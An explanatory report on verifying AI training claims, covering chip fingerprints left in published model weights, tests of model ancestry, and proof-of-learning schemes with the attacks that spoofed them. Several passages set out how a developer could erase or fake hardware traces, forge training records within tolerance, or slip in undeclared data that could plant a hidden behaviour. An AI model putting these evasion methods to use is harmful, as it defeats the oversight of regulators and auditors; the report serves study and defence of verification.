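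Honest developers rarely have a reason to initialise a model on one generation of chips and train it on another. Each chip holds its own shard of the weights, so it is natural for the same chip to initialise that shard and then train it. The 24 models with disclosed hardware support this assumption. If developers often switched generations, the trace would probably have disagreed with the disclosure in some cases, but it never did.

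Still, 24 is a small sample: a trace that pointed to the wrong training hardware one time in ten would be right 24 times in a row about 8 per cent of the time. The 24 developers had also chosen to disclose their chips, so they are the least likely to have hidden anything. A bigger sample may be hard to assemble, because Ríos and colleagues found few developers who disclosed their chips.

A match also does not identify the exact chip. The B200 and B300 give the same layout, as do the GB200 and GB300. Mahadik notes that the H800, H100 and H200, all Hopper chips, share a fingerprint. DeepSeek declared that it trained V3 on H800s. An H100 reproduced V3's starting values, but this is equally consistent with that declaration and with secret use of H100s, which US rules were meant to keep out of China. M's developer declared only "Hopper-class" chips, so the trace is specific enough to test that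 claim.

An AMD chip could also produce this layout. AMD's MI300X has 304 compute units, which play the same role as Nvidia's streaming multiprocessors. DePue ran one with only 148 or 152 units active and got the same layouts as on Blackwell. He could rule out an AMD chip for V4-Flash because AMD and Nvidia chips give different results for some calculations. Among 377 preserved values where the results differ, 363 matched Nvidia's, none matched AMD's, and 14 matched neither.

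For the other five models, DePue considers AMD unlikely, because the developer would have had to use the same unusual configuration across the whole cluster that initialised the model. The argument is a little weaker for the four models with 152 units, since splitting an AMD chip with 304 units evenly in two would give 152. But a developer training a very large model has little reason to split its chips. The distinction may not matter much for US export controls, because the AMD chips also need a licence for export to China, according to The Vanguard.

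Even a certain match to Blackwell wouldn't show where the chips were, who owned them or how the developer got access, because a chip leaves the same trace in a rented data centre in Malaysia as in a smuggled server in China. US officials have made allegations about how DeepSeek and Moonshot obtained their chips, but nobody can confirm them from the weights.

### Files without a trace

Many models can't be tested this way. If a developer generates the starting values on a server's ordinary processor (its CPU), PyTorch uses a different generator, and the layout doesn't depend on the AI chips used for training. DePue found no signature in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a later relative of the model that gave his clearest result. DeepSeek may have removed the signature from the file, but initialising on a CPU or changing the training settings would have the same effect.

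Other chips and software need their own analysis. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained its model LongCat-2.0 entirely on specialised AI chips, but the only evidence for this is the company's statement.

The method also needs the weights, which rules out most of the leading American models. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (2024) describes a way to identify chips without the weights. Different chips and software make slightly different rounding errors, which leave patterns in a model's outputs. A classifier can learn to recognise from these patterns which chip a model is currently running on. A buyer could use the technique to check whether a cloud provider serves a model on the promised hardware, but an importing state couldn't use it to learn about the model's training.

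### From a trace to a number of chips

The trace contains no information about how many chips worked on a model. DePue's estimates of chip numbers come from the hardware formula, solved for N:

N = C ÷ (L × H × U)

He estimated the training compute from the model's size and the amount of training data, and assumed values for the running time and utilisation. For V4-Flash, he estimated 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwell chips running for six to eight weeks at 35 per cent of their rated speed, with a wider range of 250 to 4,500 chips. The calculation assumes that the same type of chip initialised and trained the model.

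Barik reports in The Indian Express an estimate of about 12,000 Blackwell chips for all the models together, with a plausible range of 7,000 to 22,000. The estimate covers five training runs, because Moonshot made Kimi K3.1-Pro by training K3 further. The two largest estimates are 4,500 chips for Kimi K3 and 3,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell*.

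DePue put the cost of such clusters at $200 million to $300 million each. Mahadik says he took a price of roughly $70,000 per chip from a Wall Street Journal report about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia that would cost more than $2.5 billion. At that price, 3,000 chips cost $210 million and 4,500 cost $315 million.

These numbers have made headlines, but they are by far the weakest in the report, and The Vanguard notes that the report expresses little confidence in them. The assumed utilisation is a particular problem, because DePue's 35 per cent is at the top of the range that Denain and Wu assumed for comparable runs on H800s. At half the utilisation, V4-Flash would have needed twice as many chips for the same number of weeks. The combined range is also much narrower, in proportion, than the range for V4-Flash alone, as it would be if errors in the five estimates tended to cancel out.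 But if the assumed utilisation is too high for one run, it is probably too high for the others.

### Once developers know about the method

Since the report came out, developers have known what to remove. Overwriting the spare rows with new numbers takes seconds and doesn't change the model's behavior, since nobody uses those tokens. The faint resemblance in the other weights is harder to erase, but a developer knows its own seed and can run DePue's test on the file before releasing it.

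For its next model, the developer can generate the starting values on a CPU or choose a long random seed. PyTorch accepts 64-bit seeds, so there are about 1.8×10^19 to choose from. Even if the layout were known, trying six trillion seeds would cover only about one in three million of them. DePue's searches worked because the developers' seeds were among those he tried.

A developer can also fake a Hopper trace by initialising the model on a few Hopper chips and training it on Blackwell, or by writing software that puts the numbers where a Hopper chip would have put them. Writing that software wouldn't require a Hopper chip, because PyTorch's code is public.

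A Blackwell trace is strong evidence against a declaration like M's, because a developer that wants to hide Blackwell chips is unlikely to plant one. A Hopper trace in a model released after November 2026 is weak evidence, and so is the absence of any trace. Older models are a better source, since their developers probably didn't know that anyone could look for traces. The US official in The Decoder's account expected DeepSeek to remove such traces, but V4-Flash was released with at least 445 rows of its starting values unchanged.

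If M is an older model, the importing state has a decent chance of learning something about the hardware that trained it. If M was trained in 2027 by a developer who has followed public reporting on these traces, the state will probably find either a Hopper trace or no trace, regardless of which chips the developer used.

### Traces inherited from another model

A trace can also come from another developer's hardware. Many developers start from an existing model, called the base model, and train it further. Further training leaves the spare rows unchanged for the same reason the original training did, so those rows keep the base model's starting values and the trace of its chips.

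Kimi K3.1-Pro has a GB200-type trace, as one would expect from K3's initialisation, so the trace is no evidence about the chips Moonshot used for the further training. The mixed traces in Kimi K2.7-Code probably arose because Moonshot added a new piece to an old model and initialised that piece on newer chips.

If the importing state finds a Blackwell trace in M, the developer might reply that it started from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and did all of its own training on Hopper. That could be true, but M's declaration would then be incomplete in another way, because the European Commission's counting rules include the compute used to train the base model. The state would have to find out whether M descends from V4-Flash, and researchers have developed tests for this.

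These tests rely on the fact that the neurons in each layer of a model have no natural order. A developer can swap two neurons, along with their connections, without changing the model's answers. Which neuron ends up with which function depends on the random starting values, so there is no reason to expect two models that started from different values to line up neuron by neuron, even if they share a design and training data. A model made by training a base model further usually still lines up with it.

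A verifier can estimate how likely the base model is to resemble M this closely by chance. Because neurons are interchangeable at the random start, training was as likely to produce any reordered copy of the base model as the base model itself. The verifier makes 99 copies with the neurons in random order, then measures how similar the base model and each copy are to M. If M had an independent start, the base model has a 1 in 100 chance of being the most similar of the 100 versions. If it is the most similar, that is good evidence that the two models are related, and more copies make the evidence stronger.

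A developer can defeat this comparison by shuffling M's neurons before release, which takes almost no effort. Shuffling can also scramble the positions that DePue's method depends on. *AWM*, a method presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, treats the comparison as a linear assignment problem, which means finding the one-to-one pairing between two lists with the highest total similarity. Standard algorithms can do this without trying every pairing. The method is meant to work after fine-tuning, long further training, reinforcement learning and pruning (removing some of the weights). But once a test looks for the best pairing, every reshuffled copy of the base model scores as well as the original, so the 1-in-100 calculation no longer applies. The verifier has to compare M's score with scores for pairs of models that it knows are unrelated.

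Other tests examine a model's behaviour, so they can be used when the weights are private. One compares the probabilities that two models give to the same next tokens. A model's random initial weights also give it biases that depend on the seed and are present before training. Researchers have proposed using these biases to identify a model throughout its life, because most behavioural tests rely on patterns that emerge only after substantial training.

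A reused seed can make separately trained models look related in any test that detects a shared start. DeepSeek used the same seed for V3 and V4-Flash. If it had also used chips with the same layout and blocks of the same shape, the two models would have started with many of the same weights, even though neither descends from the other. Behaviour is an even less reliable guide to descent. Models trained on similar data with similar designs can behave identically without any copying, according to course slides from the University of Southern California's INK Lab.

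Some models are built on weights from another country, and their labels don't reveal it. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* calls this "provenance entanglement" and gives Nvidia's Nemotron family as an example. Some Nemotron models started from the weights of Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, while others started from Nvidia's own weights or from Meta's Llama. Cisco chose the family to test two methods of tracing ancestry, one of which examines the weights directly, because it could check the results against Nvidia's documentation of the base models. M's developer has no such reason to disclose its base model, and shuffled or heavily retrained weights would be harder to trace than Nemotron's.

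All of these tests need a candidate to compare M with. If the developer started from an unpublished internal model, the state has no reference file, as the USC INK Lab slides also point out. Distillation leaves no link to the parent model in the weights at all. For example, the developer could train a large parent model on Blackwell chips, then initialise M, a smaller model, on Hopper chips and train it on the parent's outputs. M would carry a genuine Hopper trace. To find out about the parent, the state would need records of the work that went into M and a way to verify them.

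## Proof-of-learning and how it was spoofed

The main record of that work is M's training transcript. The developer writes it, so the check has to work even if the developer is lying. The best-known proposal is proof-of-learning, which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Proof-of-Learning*. They designed it to catch people who claim training they didn't do, not to enforce export rules. They wanted to settle disputes between a company that had trained a model and a thief who had copied its weights, and to let a company that hires outside computers check that those computers had done the training it ordered.

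### What the prover stores and what the verifier re-runs

During training, the prover saves the weights every k steps. For each step it also records which training examples were in the batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far a step moves the weights. It encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, and signs it. It can also publish the record with a timestamp, so that a thief can't copy it and claim to have had it first.

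The verifier first checks the initial weights. If the prover says they were random, a statistical test compares each layer with the distribution that the stated initialisation method would produce. If the prover started from an existing model, it must also supply a valid record for that model. In the experiments, at least one layer failed the statistical test after an average of seven training steps on the smaller model and one on the larger, when both models were still barely better than guessing.

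Next, the verifier goes through the checkpoints one epoch at a time, an epoch being one pass through the training data. It measures the distance between each checkpoint and the next and picks the Q largest jumps. For each jump, it loads the earlier checkpoint and repeats the k steps with the recorded data and settings. If W is the set of weights the prover recorded after those steps and W′ is the set the verifier obtained, the verifier accepts the jump when

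d(W, W′) ≤ δ

Here d is a distance measure, such as the straight-line distance in a space with one dimension per weight, and δ is the tolerance. A single failure invalidates the record.

Jia and colleagues check the largest jumps first because honest training usually moves the weights by small amounts, while a forger who joins pieces of different runs creates a large jump at each join. To test this, they forged a record. They trained a model to the end and then for one more epoch, trained a second model briefly from a random start, and joined the two records. The jump at the join was about as large as the distance between two unrelated models, so checking the largest jump in each epoch would have exposed it. Checking the same number of steps at random would have found the join only one time in 390.

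A record that passes should establish that the prover correctly did the computation needed to reach the final weights. The security claim is that even a forger who already has those weights should not be able to produce a passing record with less work than honest training takes.

### Why the check needs a tolerance

The verifier can't set δ to zero because repeated runs drift apart. A chip adds up long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can vary, which changes the rounding. In three-digit arithmetic, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so these differences build up. The drift can happen on a single type of chip, and a different chip or different low-level software adds further discrepancies.

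Jia and colleagues measured the drift by repeating runs with the same starting weights, data order and settings. They expressed the error as a share of the distance between two models of the same design trained on the same data from different random starts. For ResNet-20, a small image classifier, repeating all 78,000 steps gave an error of 0.955, so an honest repetition ended up almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would. Repeating one step at a time gave an error of about 0.001. PyTorch's options for more repeatable arithmetic cut the whole-run error to 0.569, but they slowed training, lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point and did not help with the larger ResNet-50.

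The verifier re-runs short stretches because each restart from a recorded checkpoint removes the accumulated drift. The tolerance must be larger than the worst error of an honest re-run and smaller than the reference distance. The right value depends on the hardware, the model, the settings and k.

### What the check costs

The experiments trained ResNet-20 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of 50,000 small training images. Each run lasted 200 epochs of 390 steps. Jia and colleagues calculated the cost of verification from a formula and did not time it. The verifier repeats Q × k of the 390 steps in each epoch, so with one jump per epoch the costs are:

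| Steps between checkpoints (k) | Checkpoints the prover stores | Share of training the verifier repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78,000 | 0.3% |
| 12 | 6,500 | 3% |
| 100 | 780 | 26% |
| 390 | 200 | 100% |

Jia and colleagues point out that developers often save a checkpoint every epoch anyway, and that re-runs of that length still had errors well below the reference distance. With one checkpoint per epoch, the prover would need no extra storage, but the verifier would have to repeat the entire run, as the bottom row shows. Verification that uses little compute therefore requires a lot of storage. A thousand checkpoints of a model like M could take petabytes.

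The models in these experiments were also tiny. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, so if M has 200 billion, it is more than 700,000 times larger. Verification is required to succeed even when the verifier's hardware differs from the prover's, but the paper reports no experiment that trained on one type of chip and re-ran the steps on another.

### Four kinds of spoofing

Jia and colleagues assume that the forger has the final weights and the training data, and can alter the data, but doesn't know the random choices made in the original run. They count a forgery as a spoof only if it costs less than honest training. They distinguish four kinds:

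| Kind of spoofing | What the forger produces |
|---|---|
| Retraining-based | An exact copy of the owner's record |
| Stochastic | A different but valid record that ends in the same weights |
| Structurally correct | An invalid record that passes the check anyway |
| Distillation-based | A valid record for a modified model that performs equally well |

They ruled out forging an exact copy of the training record because the number of possible paths through training grows exponentially with the number of steps. They also considered a forger who creates a different valid record by working backwards from the final weights. Each backward step takes at least as much computation as a training step, and in their tests on a small network it took more than ten times as much. The starting weights produced this way also failed the test for a random start. They knew of no way to prove that working backwards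 never takes less computation than training, so they presented this as a conjecture.

### Steps smaller than the tolerance

Later the same year, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presented the first successful attack. The forger invents a chain of checkpoints, then adjusts the training images until training on them seems to lead from each checkpoint to the next.

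Their first version was meant to reach the stolen weights in one big jump at the end, and its error on CIFAR-10 was about eight times that of an honest record. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 whole numbers, so the forger has little control over an update to 270,000 weights.

The successful version of the attack spaces the invented checkpoints less than the tolerance δ apart. The forger then only has to adjust the images so that training on them barely changes the model. When the verifier repeats the steps, the model ends up almost where it started, and so within δ of the next checkpoint. The altered images look the same as the originals to the human eye.

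Each forged step takes 31 times as much computation as an honest one, but the forged record can be much shorter than 78,000 steps. In timed tests, forgeries passed verification and took less time than honest training when they had 1,000 to 4,000 steps on CIFAR-10, 1,300 to 1,700 on CIFAR-100, and 500 to 3,000 on ten categories of the larger ImageNet collection. A faster variant of the attack widened all three ranges. The attack also worked when the forger used none of the owner's images.

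The scheme's seven designers and Congyu Fang responded with *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), which defended the scheme but also exposed further weaknesses. They objected that Zhang and colleagues had let the forger choose k, which the verifier should choose. On CIFAR-100, the attack had used k = 100 and a tolerance of 10 per cent of the reference distance, and it stopped working when Fang and colleagues made both ten times smaller.

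They then showed that a forger doesn't need to alter any data. The forger places checkpoints on a straight line between a random start and the stolen weights, much closer together than the tolerance δ, and declares a learning rate close to zero. Repeating the training steps then barely moves the weights, whatever the data. The recorded and repeated moves are both much smaller than δ, so they differ by less than δ.

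Fang and colleagues calculate that forging the steps between two checkpoints takes at most as much computation as running the model forwards once, while an honest training step takes about three times that. With 100 steps between checkpoints, the forgery takes at most a three-hundredth of the computation of honest training. It passed even when the verifier re-ran every step in the record, so using more computation for verification would not have helped.

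Proof-of-learning wrongly assumed that one fixed tolerance could suit every step. Fang and colleagues instead made the tolerance depend on the size of the step, so that the difference between the recorded and repeated moves has to be smaller than both of them. This rule rejected their own forgeries and those of Zhang and colleagues, and in all five runs it still accepted an honest model trained with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual. But they could not prove that the new check was the best possible, or that no forger could get past it. A verifier reading the settings would probably notice a learning rate near zero, but Zhang and colleagues' forgeries achieve the same effect through the images, which is harder to see.

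### Choosing which steps the verifier checks

Fang and colleagues also attacked the rule of checking the largest updates. A forger who knows Q, the number of updates checked per epoch, can make Q genuine updates in each epoch, with a learning rate high enough to make them the largest in the record, and invent the rest. The verifier re-runs the genuine updates and accepts the record. In tests with Q = 5, the attack always worked. Jia and colleagues had mentioned the possibility in 2021 and suggested countering it with a larger Q, some random checks, or tests of the model's accuracy during training.

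The attack violates the assumption that if the largest updates are valid, the rest are too. Nobody knows how to choose a small set of steps whose validity would guarantee the others. But a verifier can combine random checks, which would quickly expose this forgery because most of its steps are fake, with the largest-first rule, which would still catch a single join.

Random checks can miss a forgery. If a forger fakes a fraction f of the stretches between checkpoints, n random checks find at least one fake with probability about 1 − (1 − f)^n. For a record that is 10 per cent fake, 22 checks give the 90 per cent chance that Shavit aims for. If M's developer had saved 900 checkpoints over its 90 days, those checks would repeat about 2.4 per cent of the run, or a little over two days on 8,000 chips. The detection odds hold only if the tolerance is sound, because otherwise a fake stretch can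 pass even when the verifier re-runs it.

The forgeries that worked contained checkpoints that honest training could not have produced from the recorded data and settings. Fang and colleagues tried several ways to make a fully valid record from the final weights with little computation, and all of them failed. They tested every image in the training set and found none that would move a newly initialised model closer to the target weights, which suggests that reordering the data won't work. When they generated artificial data to steer the model towards the target, moving closer to it conflicted with learning the task. An optimiser designed to pull the model towards the target still left a large gap after as much computation as honest training.

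These failures are encouraging, but they don't prove that the scheme is robust. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently prove this, because a proof would depend on unsolved problems in the theory of how neural networks learn.

### Different data, nearly the same weights

Fang and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that different data can produce the same update. A training step averages the changes computed from each example in a batch, and different sets of changes can have the same average, just as 2 and 6 have the same average as 3 and 5. So a verifier who repeats a step and gets nearly the recorded weights learns that the recorded data could have produced them, but other data might have done so too.

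The tolerance makes this worse, because the substitute data only has to produce a similar update. In an extreme case tested by Zhang and colleagues, the owner had trained on one half of CIFAR-10, and the forger presented a passing record for the owner's weights using altered images from the other half.

If M's developer trained on text that the importing state forbids, it could in principle look for permitted text that gives nearly the same updates and put that in the record. Nobody has shown that this is feasible for a large language model, and Fang and colleagues call for more study of the resources needed to make such data. They propose that the prover commit to all the data when it submits the record, so that it can't wait to see which steps the verifier picks and then invent data only for those. Shavit's argument about timing implies that a commitment made before training would be stronger.

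A large distance between weights is also poor evidence that two models had different recipes. Fang and colleagues trained 30 pairs of models on the same data with different random choices. On average, the weights of two ResNet-20 models ended up 71.5 apart, although a single model's weights were only 55.5 from zero. The verifier can therefore use closeness to check a short stretch of training from a known checkpoint, but can't learn much about whether two finished models trained on the same data by comparing their weights.

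### Proof-of-training in ownership disputes

Later work has mostly focused on stolen models. In *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) call any scheme that settles ownership by examining training records proof-of-training. They write that the weakness in schemes that re-run training steps is still unfixed. They also broke the main alternative, which looks for statistical patterns in the checkpoints without needing the training data.

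To avoid patching one attack at a time, they defined what a forger can do and sorted the possible attacks into two groups. The forger can fabricate the data or manipulate the training procedure, for example by hiding the stolen model inside the training program and pulling the weights towards it. Their mathematical analysis of both groups found that a verifier can reconstruct realistic training data from an honest record but not from a forged one.

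The verifier takes a series of recorded checkpoints and generates artificial data that would move a model along the same path. It trains new models on that data and measures their accuracy on a small set of real test examples. If several parties claim the model, the verifier accepts the claim whose record leads to the highest average accuracy. It does not need the owner's training data. Chang and colleagues report that the method resisted the attacks that had broken earlier schemes and worked better on larger models and more complex datasets, although they tested it on classical research models.

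This defence would help an importing state much less than it would help a court. A court has at least two claimants and only has to decide which record is better. The state would have only one record, because nobody disputes that M's developer trained M. It would therefore need an absolute pass mark, which it would have to calibrate on models of M's size with known training histories.

The defence also assumes the forger wants to spend less than the honest trainer did, whereas Shavit allows for one willing to spend more. And M's developer has a genuine training record, which should yield realistic data no matter which chips produced it.

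### What a valid record would show about M

Suppose M's developer hands over a full record, the record passes the state's checks with the repaired tolerance and random re-runs, and its last checkpoint has the same fingerprint as the file at the border. The state would then have good evidence that the recorded steps lead to M's weights. It could also check whether the tokens in the record total about 17 trillion, as the declared compute implies.

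The record may still leave out some of the compute. Jia and colleagues designed the scheme to catch people who claim more work than they did, but a developer facing a legal limit on compute wants to claim less. It could drop the first part of the run and present a later checkpoint as the random start. The statistical test would catch a crude attempt, since weights fail it after even a few steps of training.

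But the test only examines the distribution of the starting values, not how the developer chose them. Zhang and colleagues' forgeries began with values from the right distribution, arranged to be as close as possible to the stolen weights. The state could rule this out only if the developer committed to the seed before training. The record would also omit the experiments before the run and any parent model that generated the training data.

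Nothing in the record supports the chip claim. The developer could add a line saying "Hopper", but repeating the steps wouldn't test it, and running the same steps on fewer chips over a longer period could produce an equally valid record. Small numerical differences might in principle distinguish one chip from another, but the tolerance exists to ignore them. If the developer trained M on Blackwell chips, it could hand over the genuine record without forging anything, and a state re-running the steps on its own Hopper chips should accept it, because the scheme is meant to allow verification on different hardware.

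## Stricter replays and zero-knowledge proofs

Proof-of-learning still leaves M's developer room to cheat. The developer could drop the first weeks of the run and present a later checkpoint as the start, or forge a training record that matches the re-run within the allowed tolerance. Later schemes try to prevent this by making the re-run stricter or by replacing it with a mathematical proof.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines proof-of-training-data as any method that establishes which data produced a given set of weights. Unlike proof-of-learning, such a method has to defeat even a forger who uses more compute than honest training takes. The prover hands over its data, code and checkpoints, and the verifier should, with high probability, accept an honest record and reject one that names the wrong data. Choi and colleagues describe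 their tests as an opening proposal and don't claim to have proved them sound.

### A seed made from the data

The earlier forgeries worked partly because the forger could choose the starting weights and the training data to suit each other. Under the new protocol, the data determine the starting weights. The prover hashes each item in the dataset, joins the hashes to a 32-bit number of its own choosing, and hashes the result to get the seed:

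s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r)

Here H is a public hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the data items, ∘ means joining end to end, and r is the prover's number. Public pseudo-random generators turn s into the starting weights and the order of the data. The verifier repeats the calculation and rejects the record if it gets different starting weights.

Changing one letter in one document changes the seed, and with it the starting weights and the order of the training data. A forger therefore can't tune a document to push the weights in a chosen direction, because they have to fix the document before they know what the weights will be when training reaches it. The number r lets an honest developer run several experiments on the same data. A forger can also try different values of r, but only by guessing. Choi and colleagues argue informally that guessing is hopeless, because training could equally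 well end at any of an enormous number of models that differ from the target only in the order of their neurons. They concede that the argument fails for very simple models, where training reaches the same final weights from any starting weights.

The seed also enforces Shavit's rule that every run start from a known generator, so M's developer couldn't present a later checkpoint as the start of the run. But the developer would have had to build the seed this way before the run began. DeepSeek used the same seed for V3 and V4-Flash, so at least one leading developer doesn't do this. The protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because there is no fixed dataset to hash.

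### Models fit their latest data unusually well

Re-running training is expensive, so Choi and colleagues looked for a cheaper test that a verifier could apply to every checkpoint. They found one in a habit of neural networks that, as far as they knew, nobody had documented. Just after a model trains on a passage, it predicts that passage better than similar passages it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training goes on. They measure it as

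M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out data) − (loss on d)

where W is a checkpoint, d is a training passage, and the loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts. In an honest record, the score for each stretch of data is highest at the checkpoint saved straight after it. Checkpoints that a forger has invented show no such peak. The held-out data come from the end of the order that the seed fixes, so the prover can't pick convenient ones.

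The same measurement gives an upper bound on how much declared data the prover skipped. Skipped passages behave like held-out ones, and by definition 10 per cent of held-out passages fall in the bottom tenth for how much their score rose between two checkpoints. Passages the model trained on should rarely fall so low. If 5 per cent of the passages in a declared stretch do, the prover skipped at most about half of that stretch.

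Choi and colleagues ran these tests on 1 per cent of the data. The tests need four sets of loss measurements, each taking about a third as much compute as training on the same data, so they use 4 × 1% ÷ 3, or about 1.3 per cent of the run's compute. For M, that would be a little over a day on all 8,000 chips. The verifier then re-runs any stretch that looks odd, such as one where the weights moved much further than in neighbouring stretches, plus some chosen at random. These re-runs add to the 1.3 per cent.

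### What the tests caught and missed

The main experiments used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, trained on 8.8 billion tokens with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. By the formula 6 × P × D, training took about 6.5×10^18 operations, so M's declared run was about three million times larger. Choi and colleagues also found the memorisation effect in Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published the exact data order. The effect was stronger in larger models, up to the largest they tried (1 billion weights), but weakened towards the end of training.

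| Attack | What the forger does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Joins two runs, the second of which may have used undeclared data | Caught: the weights jump at the join, and the second run shows no memory of earlier data |
| Interpolation | Hides the join behind blended checkpoints | Caught: the blended checkpoints show no memorisation peak |
| Data subtraction | Skips 5, 50 or 95 per cent of a stretch | Flagged by the skipped-data test, for a re-run to confirm |
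| Data addition | Secretly adds 50 per cent more text, or 5 per cent of computer code | Missed by the memorisation test, caught by re-running the stretch |

They did not run the forgeries that depend on altered data or a chosen start, because they expect the seed to prevent them.

Data addition matters most to the importing state, since undeclared data means undeclared compute. The verifier can't test whether a model remembers text that the verifier has never seen. If the developer added text throughout the run, a few random re-runs would probably expose it. If it added a lot to one stretch, the weights would move suspiciously far. A modest amount in a few stretches would escape both checks. The developer could hide a larger amount by skipping some of the declared data so that the weights moved a normal distance, although the skipped-data test might then detect the omission. A threshold rule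 could tolerate a modest addition, but a developer could use that addition to plant a hidden behaviour in the model.

The verifier also needs hardware that can reproduce parts of the run. Where that is impractical, Choi and colleagues suggest that the prover re-run the chosen stretch and save checkpoints closer together. The verifier can test these in turn until the remaining work is small enough to repeat.

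### Making different chips agree

All these re-runs still have to tolerate small mismatches, because different types of chip give slightly different results. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) presents a method that removes these differences. It is meant for customers who pay a company to train a model and want an independent auditor to be able to repeat the work.

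One way to make a replay match across different chips is to calculate with more digits than the model needs and round after every operation. Differences between chips start in the last digits, so rounding should remove them. This can fail when a result lies close to the point where rounding changes direction. For example, when rounding to whole numbers, if the trainer's chip gets 2.5001 and the auditor's gets 2.4999, one rounds to 3 and the other to 2, and the two runs diverge from there. The trainer therefore records that it rounded up, and the auditor rounds the same way.

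Copying every rounding decision would cause new errors. If the trainer's chip computes 1.9999 and the auditor's computes 2.0001, both already round to 2, but an auditor who copied the trainer's "up" would get 3. So the trainer records a direction only for results far enough from a round number, and records "ignore" for the rest.

Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50 (23 million weights) from scratch and fine-tuned GPT-2 on Shakespeare. They calculated in 64-bit arithmetic and rounded to 32-bit. On all pairings of three Nvidia chips (the A40, the Titan Xp and the RTX 2080 Ti), trainer and auditor ended with identical weights. Rounding without the recorded directions did not achieve this. The costs for each training step were:

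| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 24 s | 8 s |
| Trainer, with rounding log | 28 s | 11 s |
| Auditor | 31 s | 13.5 s |
| Size of compressed log | 96 MB | 20 MB |

The GPT-2 log is about 140 times smaller than the 2.78 GB that proof-of-learning would need to store the weights at every step. The auditor needed only 20 to 25 of the recorded directions per step, so almost all of the log went unused, but nobody can yet predict which directions an auditor will need.

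The log would be enormous for a frontier run. GPT-2's steps covered 512 tokens, so the log took about 39 kilobytes per token. At that rate, M's 17 trillion tokens would need around 660 petabytes, and M's much larger layers would push the total far higher. The auditor also has to repeat the whole run, which takes 1.3 to 1.7 times the chip time of ordinary training. For M, that means 8,000 chips for four to five months. With exact matching, a verifier could instead repeat random stretches between saved checkpoints. Srivastava and colleagues left runs spread over many chips to future work.

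A trainer could try to steer the model by recording false directions, but this would give it little influence because the auditor follows a recorded direction only when its own result is near the dividing point. Differences between chips moved the final weights by an average distance of 1.1, compared with 133 for a change in the order of the data.

Srivastava and colleagues also found the effect that DePue later used to identify chips from published weights. Given the same seed, five types of Nvidia chip produced the same first 40,960 random numbers. One older chip then diverged, and the RTX 2080 Ti diverged from the 69,633rd number. They fixed this by generating random numbers in blocks of 40,960 or fewer. A developer who did the same at initialisation would make its run easier to replay and leave no trace of the chip in the spare rows.

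### Narrowing a dispute to one step

If the auditor repeats the run and gets a different model, the trainer may have cheated, or the auditor may be mistaken or lying. A court or a third government can't afford to repeat the run to find out which. Srivastava and colleagues adapted a procedure from blockchain research that narrows the dispute to a small part of the computation.

Both sides hash the weights at every checkpoint. They then hash those hashes in pairs, hash the results in pairs, and so on until one hash, the root, is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree. If the roots match, every checkpoint matches. If they don't, the two sides compare the hashes one level down, follow the earliest mismatch, and repeat until they reach the first checkpoint where they disagree. With 1,024 checkpoints this takes ten rounds. The judge then re-runs the training from the previous checkpoint,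 on which both sides agree, up to the disputed one to see who was right.

A trainer who refuses to reveal a hash fails the audit. The procedure requires exact matching because it compares hashes rather than weights. It would suit an importing state that accuses M's developer, since a neutral country with a modest cluster could resolve the dispute.

### Comparing gradients instead

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) keeps a tolerance but applies it to a more sensitive quantity, the gradient. Computed in each training step, the gradient lists how the error would respond to a small change in each weight. The verifier repeats a stretch of training from a recorded checkpoint. It then computes the gradient twice on the same batch, once with the weights it reached and once with the weights the provider recorded, and compares the two entry by entry.

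Developers often cap or scale updates before applying them, which can shrink the signs of tampering in the weights, so Su and colleagues compare gradients instead. They compare the differences at a range of percentiles, because a single overall distance can hide a large change to a few entries. To set limits on these differences, they measured how much honest re-runs differed on ten types of chip and multiplied the result by three. Without that margin, the check wrongly rejected at most 0.43 per cent of honest steps. With it, the highest rate was 1.1 per cent, which occurred when they reused limits from one dataset on another.

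OVIG was tested against four ways of cutting corners: dropping a tenth of each batch, reusing old gradients, computing at lower precision than declared, and slightly altering the data. It rejected every stretch of training that had been attacked, on language, image and image-generation models. In another test, a provider who knew the check's limits added as much as those limits allowed of a gradient that pushes the model towards a chosen wrong answer. Without a check, this changed the answer in 86 per cent of cases on Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion weights, but it never worked under OVIG.

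The attack worked just as often, 86 per cent of the time, against Su and colleagues' version of the memorisation test. That version left out the re-runs that Choi and colleagues also prescribe, so the result shows that the memorisation test isn't enough on its own. Against a proof-of-learning check on Qwen3-4B, the attack never worked when the verifier compared weights after every step, but it always worked when the verifier compared them every 2,000 steps. This is a problem for verifying M, because its developer could only afford to store checkpoints that are far apart.

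OVIG's estimated overhead was 14.3 per cent relative to training alone, with five verifiers each re-running 5 per cent of the stretches between checkpoints. The estimate is for a million-step run that trained only 24.9 million of Qwen3-4B's weights, saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps and stored 46 GiB of evidence. Keeping the same number of checkpoints for 200 billion weights would take M's developer roughly 400 terabytes of storage, which is manageable at that scale.

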